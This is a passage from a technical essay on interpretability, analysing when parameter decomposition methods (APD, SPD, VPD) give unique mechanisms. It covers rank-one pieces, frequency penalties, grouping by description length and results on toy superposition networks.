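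Suppose that W has columns (2, 1) and (1, 2), and that every input lies along one of the two axes. Splitting W by columns gives one piece for each axis, so each input needs only one piece. Singular value decomposition gives a piece with singular value 3 that responds to the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a piece with singular value 1 that responds to (0.71, −0.71). Every input needs both pieces, because each axis has components of equal size along the two directions. For example, the input (1, 0) gives the output (2, 1), which is the sum of (1.5, 1.5) from the first piece and (0.5, −0.5) from the second. Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD to a singular value decomposition that allows more pieces than the rank and accounts for the pieces' effects on later layers.

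### When the inputs fix the pieces

The other criteria can select a basis because they refer to inputs. Suppose the matrix's output is the network's output, so that every change in it counts. On an input x, removing a piece changes the output by (V·x)U. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that removing any unneeded piece by itself leave the output unchanged, so a piece is unneeded on x only if V·x = 0.

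In the earlier example, the matrix is the identity and every input lies on one of the two axes. The aligned pieces, (1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ and (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ, each give zero on one axis, so every input needs only one piece. Rotating the pieces by 45 degrees makes them read and write along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). On the input (1, 0), the first rotated piece contributes (0.5, 0.5) and the second (0.5, −0.5). Leaving out either one gives the wrong output, so every input needs both pieces. Both pairs add up to the identity, but minimality selects the aligned pair.

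No other pair does as well. More generally, any two non-parallel input directions x₁ and x₂ fix the pieces of any 2-by-2 matrix W of rank two. To prove this, let each input lie along x₁ or x₂, and split W into any number of non-zero rank-one pieces. Since Wx is never zero, the lowest possible average is one active piece per input. To reach it, all pieces but one must send x₁ to zero, and all but one must send x₂ to zero. If the same piece were the exception for both directions, every other piece would be zero and W would have rank one. One piece must therefore be active on x₁ and send x₂ to zero, another must be active on x₂ and send x₁ to zero, and there can be no third.

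This determines the pieces. V₁ has to be perpendicular to x₂, and U₁ has to satisfy

(V₁·x₁)U₁ = Wx₁.

Doubling the length of V₁ halves the length of U₁ and leaves the piece U₁V₁ᵀ unchanged. The second piece is determined in the same way, so only the order of the pieces and the relative scale of U and V within each piece remain free. Allowing more pieces makes no difference, because any extra piece would have to be zero.

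The proof also shows that the reading direction for x₁ is usually not x₁ itself. If x₁ is (1, 0) and x₂ is (0.6, 0.8), then V₁ is proportional to (1, −0.75), which is tilted away from x₁ so that its dot product with x₂ is zero. The argument extends to d independent input directions and an invertible d-by-d matrix, where each piece responds to one direction and gives zero on the other d − 1.

Real inputs often combine several features. Suppose that a share q of the inputs to the identity matrix are mixtures of both axes, such as (0.6, 0.8). A mixture needs both aligned pieces, so the average number of aligned pieces needed per input rises to 1 + q. Every input needs both rotated pieces, except a mixture that lies exactly along one of the rotated directions. If the mixtures are spread out, the aligned pair needs 1 − q fewer pieces per input on average, and this difference shrinks to zero as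 q approaches 1.

If the inputs fill the whole plane, the criteria cannot distinguish between the pairs. Each piece is inactive only for inputs on a single line, and an input almost never falls exactly on that line, so every pair needs both pieces for almost every input. Any two reading directions that are not parallel will work, because one can always solve for writing directions that make the sum correct. The tied pairs therefore include more than the rotations of the aligned pair.

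Bushnaq and colleagues accept this kind of tie. In one of their toy networks, SPD split a matrix of rank 50 into 50 subcomponents that "need not align with any particular basis". They argue that this is harmless because the subcomponents are used together and add up to the same matrix. The argument holds as long as somebody then groups them into one component. The explanatory post *making sense of parameter space decomposition* likewise describes the mechanism as the sum of the two pieces that SPD found for an identity matrix, and attaches no special meaning to the particular pair.

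Even when the criteria have a unique best answer, its loss may be only slightly lower than that of an alternative. Take the simplified loss from the previous section, with p = 1, β = 0.003 and axis inputs of length one. The loss per input is about 0.003 for the aligned pair and about 0.006 for the pair rotated by 45 degrees. A pair rotated by 3 degrees gets an importance of 0 for the second piece, so counting the pieces in use doesn't distinguish it from the aligned pair. Its output error raises its loss by about 0.0009. The aligned pair is still the optimum, but training must be sensitive to that small difference to find it.

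### Three directions in a plane

Now let the inputs to the identity matrix lie along three equally common directions at 120 degrees to each other:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The pieces v₁v₁ᵀ, v₂v₂ᵀ and v₃v₃ᵀ, one per direction, each return their own direction correctly, but they add up to 1.5 times the identity. Scaling each piece by two-thirds makes the sum equal the identity. But then v₁ gets only two-thirds of its output from its own piece and the rest from the other two, so every input needs all three pieces.

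The best decomposition has only two pieces. Each piece can map at most one of the three directions to zero, because a piece that maps two of them to zero is zero on the whole plane. Each piece is therefore needed on at least two-thirds of the inputs. The identity has rank two, so there must be at least two pieces, and the average number needed per input cannot be lower than 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. Two pieces reach this minimum if one maps v₁ to itself and v₂ to zero, while the other maps v₂ to itself and v₁ to zero. The input v₃ has no piece of its own. Since v₃ = −v₁ − v₂, it requires both pieces, in negative amounts.

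The direction without its own piece could just as well have been v₁ or v₂, so three different pairs reach 4/3, and the criteria do not favor any of them. The same counting applies to other numbers of directions in the plane.

| Equally common input directions | Lowest average number of pieces | Pairs that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 3 |
| 5 | 8/5 | 10 |
| n | 2 − 2/n | n(n − 1)/2 |
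| The whole plane | 2 | Infinitely many |

These ties are more troublesome than the one for inputs that fill the plane. When inputs fill the plane, both pieces are active on every input, which is a clear sign that they belong together. With three directions, the two pieces are active together on only a third of the inputs, and each is active alone on another third, so they look like two separate mechanisms. A researcher who saw only one of the three pairs could give each piece a plausible label and would have no sign that the other pairs existed.

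Unequal frequencies break the tie. If the direction without its own piece makes up a share f of the inputs, the average is 1 + f, so it is best to leave out the rarest direction. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20% for v₁, v₂ and v₃, leaving out v₃ gives 1.2, against 1.3 for v₂ and 1.5 for v₁. If the shares change to 30%, 20% and 50% while the matrix and the three directions that occur stay the same, leaving out v₃ gives 1.5, and the best pair now leaves out v₂.

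Higher dimensions make matters worse. Let the inputs lie along n equally common directions in d dimensions, where any d of them are independent. A piece can then ignore at most d − 1 of the directions. The lowest average is

d(n − d + 1)/n.

For 500 directions in 100 dimensions, this is 80.2 of the 100 pieces. Which 100 directions get their own piece is arbitrary, and the number of possible choices is enormous. As long as every output change counts, a matrix that carries many more features than it has dimensions barely has a sparse decomposition.

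Without mechanistic faithfulness, a trick like the lookup table's could make the first guess work, as *making sense of parameter space decomposition* shows for a similar case. The trick keeps v₁v₁ᵀ, v₂v₂ᵀ and v₃v₃ᵀ at full size and corrects their sum by adding a filler of −0.5 times the identity. The filler counts as unimportant on every input, and each of the three pieces counts as important only on its own direction. If a test removes all the unimportant parts together, every output is right with one piece per input, which is lower than 4/3. But if a test on v₁ leaves in the piece for v₂, the output is off by −0.5v₂, so the trick fails under random or adversarial masks.

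### How later layers change the answer

The layers after a weight matrix in the middle of a network may erase some changes in its output. Let the next matrix M have three outputs, where output k is vₖ·h for an activation h and v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the three directions above. For h = v₁ the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. M has rank two, so if every change in its output counts, the lowest average is again 4/3.

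If a ReLU follows M, the outputs for h = v₁ become 1, 0 and 0. We can split M into three pieces, one for each output. On v₁, the second piece contributes −0.5 to the second output, and a mask can shrink this to any value between −0.5 and 0. The ReLU turns all of these values into 0, so the mask has no effect and the second piece is not needed. The third piece is not needed for the same reason. Each input therefore needs only one piece, and the average falls from 4/3 to 1 with the same M and inputs. This is how SPD can find more mechanisms in a matrix than its rank. *making sense of parameter space decomposition* adds that the ReLU may not remove all the interference on some rare inputs, which then need extra pieces.

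Later layers can also create ambiguity. Suppose that the inputs to the identity matrix lie on the two axes again, but later layers read only the first output coordinate. The piece (1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ is needed on the first axis, and (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ is never needed. Exactly the same is true of the pieces

(1, 7)(1, 0)ᵀ and (0, 1)(−7, 1)ᵀ,

which also add up to the identity. The 7 could be any number, because the later layers ignore the coordinate it affects. Directions that never occur in the data cause the same problem on the input side. If every input lies on the first axis, one can replace the first piece with (1, 0)(1, 7)ᵀ and let the other piece make up the difference.

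So selecting a decomposition requires the inputs and the later layers as well as the weights and the criteria. Where the inputs do not vary, or the later layers do not respond, the pieces are undetermined.

### Whether dependence on the data is a defect

For some matrices, any rule that chooses a pair of rank-one pieces must use outside information or an arbitrary preference for certain axes. The identity matrix is an example, because it stays the same when one rotates its input and output axes together. A rule that used only the matrix and treated all directions alike would have to return pieces that also stay the same under every rotation, and no pair of rank-one pieces does.

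The definition of a mechanism also refers to inputs, and the weights alone do not show which inputs occur. If a network only receives inputs on two axes, it is reasonable to call the pieces aligned with those axes its mechanisms, even though the matrix could process every other direction equally well. In this respect, the choice of mechanisms depends on the data because of what "used" means.

Dependence on frequency is harder to defend. In the three-direction example, the identity matrix processes v₁, v₂ and v₃ in exactly the same way, yet the rarest of them gets no piece of its own. This unequal treatment doesn't correspond to any difference inside the network, although it can be called efficient coding, since a short description gives most of its detail to common cases. The problem would also affect the cases that safety researchers care about most, since a shared piece is most likely to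 hide rare behaviour.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition makes fewer assumptions than activation-based methods because it stays within the original architecture, "letting the network itself tell us what the form of its computation is". The examples support this only in part. The sum constraint rules out units that the architecture could not contain, such as three full-size pieces for the identity matrix, but the choice of data also affects which of the remaining decompositions is selected.

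They also criticise activation-based methods because it is hard to predict from them how a network's algorithm will perform on a different distribution. Parameter components have an advantage here. The aligned pieces of the identity matrix sum to it exactly, so keeping both gives the right output even on a new kind of input, though the decomposition becomes less sparse. The learned importances have no such guarantee, because a predictor trained only on axis inputs might drop a piece that a mixture needs.

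### Changing the coordinates of a hidden layer

Another kind of arbitrariness does no harm to most of the criteria. Recall that in a purely linear hidden layer, one can multiply the activation h by any invertible matrix B and undo the change in the next weight matrix:

W_in becomes BW_in, and W_out becomes W_outB⁻¹.

The network's components can simply follow the change. A subcomponent of W_in gets the writing direction BU and keeps its V, while a subcomponent of W_out gets the reading direction B⁻ᵀV and keeps its U. The amount that the second kind reads does not change, since

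(B⁻ᵀV)·(Bh) = V·h.

Every ablation mask therefore gives the same output before and after. The new components have the same importances and add up to the new weights, so a decomposition that was minimal and mechanistically faithful remains so. The criteria therefore cannot select a coordinate system for the hidden layer. Singular value decomposition is worse, because the directions it finds depend on the coordinate system. For the matrix with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2), multiplying the first hidden coordinate by 10 turns the strongest reading direction from 45 degrees to about 27 degrees, although the network's inputs and outputs stay the same.

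Rank also stays the same under any such change, because multiplying by an invertible matrix cannot alter it. Penalties on the size of weights can change, because stretching alters singular values, although rotation does not. Suppose a component has a singular value of 1 in each of two successive matrices. Under APD's simplicity penalty with p = 0.5, its penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If one multiplies its hidden coordinate by 10 and divides the next matrix's weights by 10, the singular values become 10 and 0.1, and the penalty rises to 3.48, while the rank is still one in each matrix. A ReLU layer also permits this rescaling, because the factor is positive. Two networks that compute the same function in the same way can therefore get different APD decompositions.

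The mean squared error that APD and SPD use for parameter faithfulness has the same weakness, as does VPD's penalty on Δ. If the components sum exactly to the original weights, the error is zero in every coordinate system. In practice some error remains, and the scaling of the hidden layer determines which errors are penalized most.

The post *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps* describes a related problem, applying APD to the identity matrix with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. APD's simplicity loss depends on a component's overall scale, and APD seemed to behave better in some circumstances once the loss was changed to remove this dependence.

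Rank is also limited because its definition depends on the network's layers, as Braun and colleagues point out. A network that spreads a computation over several layers may get a higher total rank than one that does essentially the same computation in a single layer. The researchers would prefer a measure that ignores such differences, and they suggest one might come from the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can vary without making the network perform worse.

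### Theorems that rest on sparsity

There is a large mathematical literature on when sparsity makes a factorisation unique, and the linear case above fits into it. Write the inputs as the rows of a matrix X. The outputs are then

XWᵀ = (XV)Uᵀ,

where each row of XV lists how much the pieces read from one input. Minimality asks for as many zeros in XV as possible. The sum constraint lets one replace V with VR⁻ᵀ for any invertible R, but most choices of R turn zeros into other numbers. Sparsity can therefore select a basis where the sum cannot.

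*Sparsity Induced Identifiability in Matrix Tri-Factorisation* (Mu, 2026) reviews research on data matrices written as a product ABᵀ, including results linking sparse coefficients in A to the uniqueness of the factors under suitable conditions. The paper extends recovery guarantees to products of three matrices, ASBᵀ, where the middle matrix adds further ambiguity.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when a trained classifier recovers the hidden variables behind its data. They assume that the hidden variables determine the label probabilities through a linear map followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. They also assume that training reaches the global optimum and that the layer is wide enough. Under these assumptions, the part of the activation that affects the classification is a linear mixture of the hidden variables. As with the weights, recovering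 the individual variables would still require undoing an unknown matrix. If the layer is too narrow, the best encoder is generally nonlinear and even this result fails.

One way to separate the variables is to assume sparsity, meaning that at most k hidden variables are non-zero at once. Let A be the matrix that mixes them. Zhou and Klindt require the "spark" of A, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, to be greater than 2k. This ensures that two different k-sparse vectors cannot give the same activation. If they did, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries and A would map it to zero, so some set of at most 2k columns would be linearly dependent, which the condition forbids. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a similar result for a dictionary with a particular sparse structure.

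These results guarantee a unique code once the mixing matrix or dictionary is given. Finding the dictionary is a separate problem that corresponds more closely to finding U and V.

Zhou and Klindt's other route, which does not need this step, assumes exactly as many neurons as hidden variables, non-negative activations, a particular sparse distribution of the variables, a fixed variance within each class and as little total activity as possible. Each neuron must then represent one variable, up to order and positive scale. In simulations with ten random starts, every type of network they tried recovered the variables up to a linear mixture, but only the combination of sparse data and a non-negative output layer separated the variables.

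The three directions at 120 degrees show why such theorems do not carry over to parameter decomposition. If only one of the three is present at a time, k is 1. The three vectors are linearly dependent but no two of them are, so the spark is 3, which is greater than 2k = 2. Sparse coding can therefore recover which direction is present, with one unit per input. Yet the identity matrix has three tied decompositions that need an average of 4/3 pieces per input. A sparse code may be a nonlinear function of the activation h, but a rank-one piece depends on h only through the linear amount V·h. Since v₁ = −v₂ − v₃, if V·h is zero for v₂ and v₃, it is also zero for v₁, so no piece can respond to v₁ alone.

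*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) comes closer to the idea of a mechanism. It defines the factors behind a set of observations by how they act on the observations, regardless of the factors' probabilities. In the simplest version, each factor affects its own set of observed coordinates, as when every object in an image controls separate pixels, and no factor can be split into smaller factors that also act on separate coordinates. If a learned model has the same number of factors and they also act on separate coordinates, it recovers the true factors up to their order and an invertible change within each one. The theorem also assumes smooth, locally invertible maps.

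Matthes and colleagues also prove versions in which the sets of coordinates may overlap. One requires that no set contains another and that the learned model has no more non-zero connections from factors to coordinates than the true one. Another assumes a gap in sparsity between the true factors and mixtures of them.

These results leave open an invertible change within each factor. The same freedom remains inside a component of rank two or more, so a theorem of this kind would identify the component but not its rank-one pieces. Unlike the choice among the three pairs above, the results do not depend on how often each factor value occurs. However, they require a fixed set of observed coordinates, such as pixels, and the hidden layers of a network often have no such preferred coordinates.

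There appears to be no published theorem on when APD, SPD or VPD has a unique optimum. The SPD paper comes closest, claiming in a footnote, without proof, that any penalty just above zero is enough in an idealised setting. Even if true, this would still allow ties. The three-direction example can meet all the idealised conditions, since unneeded pieces have exactly no effect on the output, yet three decompositions are equally good.

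A theorem for realistic networks would also have to allow for error. Bushnaq and colleagues note that requiring complete robustness to adversarial ablation can rule out decompositions that seem intuitively right, because many tiny effects can add up. A theorem with that requirement might therefore apply to few networks of interest. A looser theorem would have to specify how much error it allows and how much two decompositions within that limit can differ. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness is enough. They call components that meet all the criteria "strong candidates" for a network's true mechanisms, provided one accepts that networks beyond toy size have such mechanisms.

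## How large a mechanism is: rank, frequency and grouping

Even if the inputs and the later layers fixed every reading and writing direction in a network, the result would only be a list of rank-one pieces, which would not show how many mechanisms the network has. One mechanism may need several pieces, sometimes in different matrices, and one piece may have two unrelated functions. To draw boundaries between mechanisms, VPD adds a penalty on frequent use and a procedure for grouping pieces, both of which have settings that a researcher must choose.

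### Mechanisms that need several pieces

A rank-one piece reads a single number from an activation, its component along V. A mechanism that has to pass on two independent numbers, such as the coordinates of a point in a plane, therefore needs at least two pieces in each matrix it goes through. The simplest case is the identity matrix with inputs spread across the plane.

A mechanism can also extend over several matrices. In an attention layer, one matrix computes a query for each token and another computes a key. The dot product of a query and a key determines how much one token draws on another, so a piece of the query matrix has no effect unless some key has a component along that piece's writing direction. In one attention head of the language model GPT-2 small, *Weights Read and Write Features* found a query piece that responds to names and a key piece that responds to tokens following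 names. The head needs both to direct attention from a name to a token that followed a name earlier in the text, so the pair is a better candidate for a mechanism than either piece alone.

The number of pieces a mechanism seems to have also depends on the inputs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* gives the example of a toy network that compresses five input features into two dimensions, passes them through an identity matrix and expands them again. The method found a single rank-one piece of the identity matrix, which mapped a feature's direction to itself, when the target data contained only that feature, but it found the whole rank-two matrix when the data contained three features.

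Narrow data can merge separate mechanisms too. If two pieces of a matrix are always used together and each always reads the same amount, their combined output is always the same vector, which one rank-one piece can produce. The paper decomposed VPD's four-layer language model for two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and found 77 pieces, whereas the same prompts use 1,708 in the VPD decomposition. The paper advises choosing target data that split the components "at the desired granularity", which makes the size of a mechanism partly the researcher's decision.

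### One piece with two jobs

Recall that SPD has no simplicity loss, because its pieces already have rank one. But rank can't separate two jobs that share a direction. If mechanisms A and B write along the same vector U, then

UV_Aᵀ + UV_Bᵀ = U(V_A + V_B)ᵀ,

and the sum again has rank one. The same happens if they share a reading direction:

U_AVᵀ + U_BVᵀ = (U_A + U_B)Vᵀ.

For example, the rank-one pieces (1, −1)(1, 0)ᵀ and (1, −1)(0, −1)ᵀ add up to another rank-one piece, (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ. Suppose every input lies on one of the two axes and a ReLU follows. The input (1, 0) gives (1, −1), so only the first neuron is active after the ReLU. The input (0, 1) gives (−1, 1), so only the second neuron is active. The combined piece does one job when the input's dot product with (1, −1) is positive and another when it is negative. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some VPD decompositions,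 where a piece seemed to take part in two unrelated computations depending on the sign of the corresponding dot product.

Minimality gives no reason to split such a piece. Each input needs one piece whether the two jobs are separate or combined, so the average is 1 either way. The earlier proof that two input directions fix the pieces does not apply, because it was for a matrix of rank two. If some inputs require both jobs, the combined piece is even better by the minimality criterion. For example, if each job is needed on 10% of inputs and both on 1%, separate pieces add 0.20 to the average number in use, while the combined piece adds 0.19.

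Bushnaq and colleagues also mention a theoretical network with 64 circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide, where one circuit is in use at a time. *Ping pong computation in superposition* explains how such networks work. Each layer consists of blocks of neurons, and each input carries the labels of two blocks, between which the signal alternates from layer to layer. The label of the destination block adds a large negative number to every other block, which silences them. Eight blocks give 8 × 8 = 64 ordered pairs, one for each circuit. If each block holds a single neuron, the eight circuits that start from the same block all read from the same neuron, so their weights add up to a rank-one matrix. This matrix is needed exactly when one of the eight circuits is, and one piece satisfies minimality as well as eight do.

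### A penalty on frequent use

VPD's frequency penalty is meant to break this tie. Let s be the number of tokens in a batch on which a piece is needed, and treat its importance as either 0 or 1. The penalty on the piece is proportional to

s · log₂(1 + s).

This is roughly f log₂f plus a multiple of f, where f is the frequency, or the share of tokens on which the piece is needed. The multiple of f has the same form as the minimality penalty and adds to it. The f log₂f part matters here because it makes the penalty grow slightly faster than the number of uses.

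| How 2,000 uses are divided | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| One piece with 2,000 uses | 21,933 |
| Two pieces with 1,000 uses each | 19,934 |
| Eight pieces with 250 uses each | 15,943 |

Splitting a piece into two equally frequent ones saves about 1 per use, and splitting it into eight saves about 3. The saving is much smaller when a rare job shares a piece with a common one. If the common job occurs on 1,000 tokens and the rare one on 5, splitting the piece saves only 44 in total, so there is little training pressure to separate them.

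Overlap also reduces the benefit of keeping two jobs separate. In VPD, the coefficient on the minimality penalty is twice the coefficient on the frequency penalty. At this ratio, combining two jobs that each occur on 1,000 tokens gives a lower total penalty once they share more than about 140 tokens, or 14%. For jobs that each occur on only 10 tokens, the threshold is about 24%. The coefficients therefore limit how much two jobs can overlap and still count as separate, and the limit depends on how common the jobs are.

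Bushnaq and colleagues justify the formula by the number of bits it takes to describe a piece. Suppose each of its numbers is stored with b bits. Rounding then shifts the piece by some distance δ, which halves with every extra bit. If a shift of δ adds an error of about aδⁿ to the output at each use, where a and n are constants, then s uses add s · aδⁿ. To keep the total error below a fixed limit, b must increase with s by

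(1/n) · log₂s.

With n = 2, a piece used 1,024 times needs 5 more bits per number than a piece used once. The total number of bits needed to describe a piece at each of its s uses therefore includes a term proportional to s log₂s.

This argument supports the shape of the penalty but not its coefficient. It assumes that rounding errors do equal damage in all pieces, and none on inputs where a piece is not needed. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the formula mainly because of "empirical iteration". In their experience, too low a coefficient tends to produce fewer pieces, each with several unrelated jobs. They suggest starting at half the minimality coefficient, and lowering the minimality coefficient if the two together make the decomposition too sparse.

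Neither rank nor frequency measures simplicity directly. In a matrix that feeds 3,072 neurons, a rank-one piece that writes to one neuron and a rank-one piece that writes to all of them get the same penalty if they are equally frequent, although the second piece's effect may take far longer to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues want short descriptions of the whole computation, including what happens at the neurons, and they treat a short description of the weights in use as a proxy for that. They consider finding a principled, general measure of how simple a piece's computation is to be an open problem.

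### Grouping pieces into components

To find mechanisms with several pieces, Bushnaq and colleagues group the pieces after training. They first round the importances, so that anything above 0.01 counts as 1 and the rest as 0. A group is important on a token if any of its members is. If there are k groups, and group i has total rank rᵢ and is important on sᵢ tokens, the cost of the grouping is

Σ sᵢ(log₂k + α · rᵢ), summed over all groups.

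This is APD's description length summed over many tokens, but α now has a different meaning. In APD, α was the precision used to state how strongly a component acts. That never fully justified penalizing rank, since anyone rerunning the network only needs to know which components to switch on. In VPD's version, the log₂k term is the number of bits needed to name a group to a reader who already has the list of groups. The rank term is the description length needed to give a group's matrices to a reader who has no list and wants to understand one token. So α expresses how much the researcher minds having more weights to inspect for each token.

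Every piece starts as its own group. The procedure calculates how much each possible merger would change the objective being minimized, and ranks the mergers from best to worst. It then picks one at random, with a strong preference for the top of the ranking, because always taking the best could trap it in a poor grouping. The best merger has an 18% chance of being picked, and the best five together have 63%. Merging continues until one group is left, and the researchers then go back to the point where further mergers began to raise the objective.

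A merger has a benefit and a drawback. Tokens that need both groups now require only one name instead of two, but tokens that need only one of them now come with the weights of both. Take two rank-one pieces that are each important on s tokens, and let co be the share of one piece's tokens on which the other is important too. Separately, they cost

2s(log₂k + α).

Together they form a group of rank two that is important on (2 − co)s tokens. If we ignore the small change in k, its cost is

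(2 − co)s(log₂k + 2α).

Merging is therefore cheaper if

α < [co/(1 − co)] · log₂k/2.

VPD's language model ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use. For k = 10,000, log₂k is 13.29, and the condition gives the following thresholds.

| α | Overlap (co) above which two pieces merge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 6.64 | 50% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 60 | 90% |

If two pieces are each important on 1,000 tokens and share 300 of them, the penalty at α = 1 is about 28,600 for keeping them separate and 26,000 for merging them, so they merge. At α = 6.64, for the same network and data, the penalties are about 39,900 and 45,200, so they stay separate.

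The earlier identity matrix example shows the same effect. Its inputs lie on one of two axes, except for a share q that are mixtures. Each aligned piece is needed on half of the axis inputs and all the mixtures, so co = 2q/(1 + q). At α = 1, the two pieces merge once mixtures make up more than 7% of the inputs, but at α = 6.64 they merge only above a third. For any share in between, α determines whether the same matrix and inputs give two mechanisms or one.

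The number of groups, k, also affects the required overlap. With 100 groups, α = 1 requires an overlap of 23% instead of 13%, so whether two pieces belong together depends partly on how many unrelated pieces the network has.

### How far the grouping can be trusted

Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they warn that the components they report may not be the best possible grouping. They mention the option of deriving α from a threshold on how often pieces are active together. But choosing that threshold means deciding beforehand how much overlap makes one mechanism, which the grouping was supposed to determine.

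The procedure also compares importances only at the same token, which is a serious gap for attention. An induction head, for example, continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Its query piece may be needed at the current token and its key piece at an earlier one. Their overlap would then be zero, so no positive α would merge them, even though neither piece works without the other.

Grouping also comes after the adversarial tests, which makes the tests stricter than the definition of a component requires. The two pieces described earlier that cancel each other both count as important because VPD can scale them separately. If they formed a single component, one mask would scale both by the same factor, so the output would never change and the component would count as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much this matters in practice, and they suggest that later methods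 could learn the groups during training.

Few published findings depend on the grouping so far. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues studied toy networks whose groups were already known. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues used grouping "only rarely", because single pieces were usually interpretable without it. Grouped components from repeated runs also matched each other only slightly better than single pieces did. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* labels and edits single pieces.

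*Weights Read and Write Features* connects pieces without merging them. For two pieces in successive matrices, it averages how much the earlier piece writes on tokens where the later one is in use, then multiplies the result by the dot product of the earlier piece's U and the later piece's V. A high score suggests that the later piece reads what the earlier one wrote. This avoids having to choose α, but it doesn't settle where a mechanism ends, because a piece can be linked to many others with no obvious place to cut. A clear label doesn't show that a piece is a whole mechanism either, since the query piece that responds to names has a clear label but is only half of a pair.

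### Whether several levels of detail can be right

A boundary that moves with α is a problem only if there has to be a single correct boundary. Bushnaq and colleagues would like a decomposition to offer a "variable resolution scale", with short descriptions that include only the most important pieces and longer ones that recover the model's full performance. Their proposal is about how many pieces to include, but one can make the same case for how the pieces are grouped. Within one run of the merging procedure, every larger group is the sum of smaller ones, and the groups add up to the same weights at every stage, so the coarse and fine descriptions do not contradict each other. A researcher can use whichever suits the question.

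Coarser groups can also remove an ambiguity. For inputs at 120 degrees to each other, three pairs of pieces were tied. In each pair, one piece is needed in half of the cases where the other is used, so co is 50%. With 10,000 groups and α below 6.64, the two pieces in each pair merge into the whole identity matrix, so it no longer matters which pair is chosen. But the description no longer records that some inputs need only part of the matrix.

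The argument has limits, however. The procedure picks mergers at random, and α affects their ranking, so one run may join piece A to B while another joins A to C. These groupings conflict, and neither is a more detailed version of the other. Some boundaries also look like mistakes at any level of detail, and the frequency penalty would have little purpose if every grouping were acceptable. For example, a piece that does one job for positive amounts and an unrelated job for negative ones is not a broader mechanism, because the two jobs share only a direction.

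It can be hard to tell a legitimate coarse unit from an incomplete decomposition. For example, one key piece in GPT-2 small responds to tokens following any name. *Weights Read and Write Features* had looked for something more specific, such as a piece for the token after "John", and suggests that some mechanisms may need a finer decomposition. But the network might use one general piece for all names. Ablation can help decide this. If one part of the piece can be removed on inputs about John without changing the output, and another part on inputs about Mary, the finer boundary exists in the network's behaviour and not just in the description.

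Two equally frequent pieces that are always needed together merge at any α, and two that are never needed together stay separate at any α above zero. For pieces that are only sometimes needed together, a researcher can at least report how far α could move before the boundary changed. With 10,000 groups, two pieces that overlap 90% of the time form one component for any α up to about 60, but two that overlap 18% of the time do so only up to about 1.5.

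## Evidence from toy networks whose mechanisms are known

A researcher who already knows a network's mechanisms can check whether a decomposition finds them. Most early tests of parameter decomposition therefore used small networks trained on artificial tasks, where the task suggests what the mechanisms should be. SPD and, less reliably, APD found the expected mechanisms in most of these networks. But researchers mostly chose tasks where minimality already favours the expected answer, and for one network they had to revise their view of the right answer.

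### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model of superposition has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. It computes

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where x lists the features. In the smaller version, W turns five features into two numbers, and its transpose turns these back into five. Each feature is absent 95% of the time and otherwise has a value between 0 and 1. Because features seldom occur together, the network can give each one its own direction in the plane, and the five columns of W form a pentagon. A larger version squeezes 40 features into ten dimensions.

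Braun and colleagues treated the columns of W as the mechanisms, one for each feature. When a feature is absent, its column is multiplied by zero. When the network uses W again, transposed, the bias and the ReLU remove the small amounts that leak in from other features. To score APD, they compared each column with the matching column of the most similar component, measuring the ratio of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues later ran SPD on the same task.

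| Network | Method | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the five-feature network, and 15 of them shrank to a negligible size. It produced the same result from different random starts. APD was brittle on this network. It worked only after Braun and colleagues computed the attributions from the decomposed network instead of the target model, and that change didn't help elsewhere.

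A decomposition can get perfect scores on both measures without separating the features. One whose only component is W itself would score 1 on both, because every column would match itself. The evidence that APD separated the features comes from plots of the individual components. SPD's pieces have rank one, so none of them can hold two columns that point in different directions.

The expected answer is also the one that minimality favours. Of the inputs to the five-feature network that contain any feature, 90% contain exactly one. Since the five columns point in five different directions, using the fewest pieces per input on average requires five pieces, each reading one feature and ignoring the other four. The experiment therefore tests mainly whether training can find the best answer. That test is useful because APD only just passed it, but it provides little evidence about networks in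 which several decompositions are almost equally sparse.

### An added identity matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix between W and its transpose. This matrix only copies a two-dimensional vector, but a transcoder could split it into five units, one per feature. SPD found the expected five subcomponents for W and two for the identity matrix. In the larger version, it found 40 for W and ten for the identity matrix. The cosines for W were again 1.000, with length ratios of 0.992 and 1.031. APD failed on this network.

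The result is good evidence against feature splitting in a simple case, but it doesn't show that the two pieces are unique, since other pairs also sum to the identity matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues expected almost every input to need both pieces and counted them as one mechanism.

### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

The toy model of compressed computation has 100 input features, each present 1% of the time with a value between −1 and 1. For each feature x, it has to output x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix maps the features to a 1,000-dimensional vector, with a direction for each feature. A single layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads this vector and adds its output back to the vector, and the transpose of the random matrix then produces the model's outputs. The vector also carries x past the neurons unchanged, so the neurons only have to compute ReLU(x), but for twice as many features as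 there are neurons.

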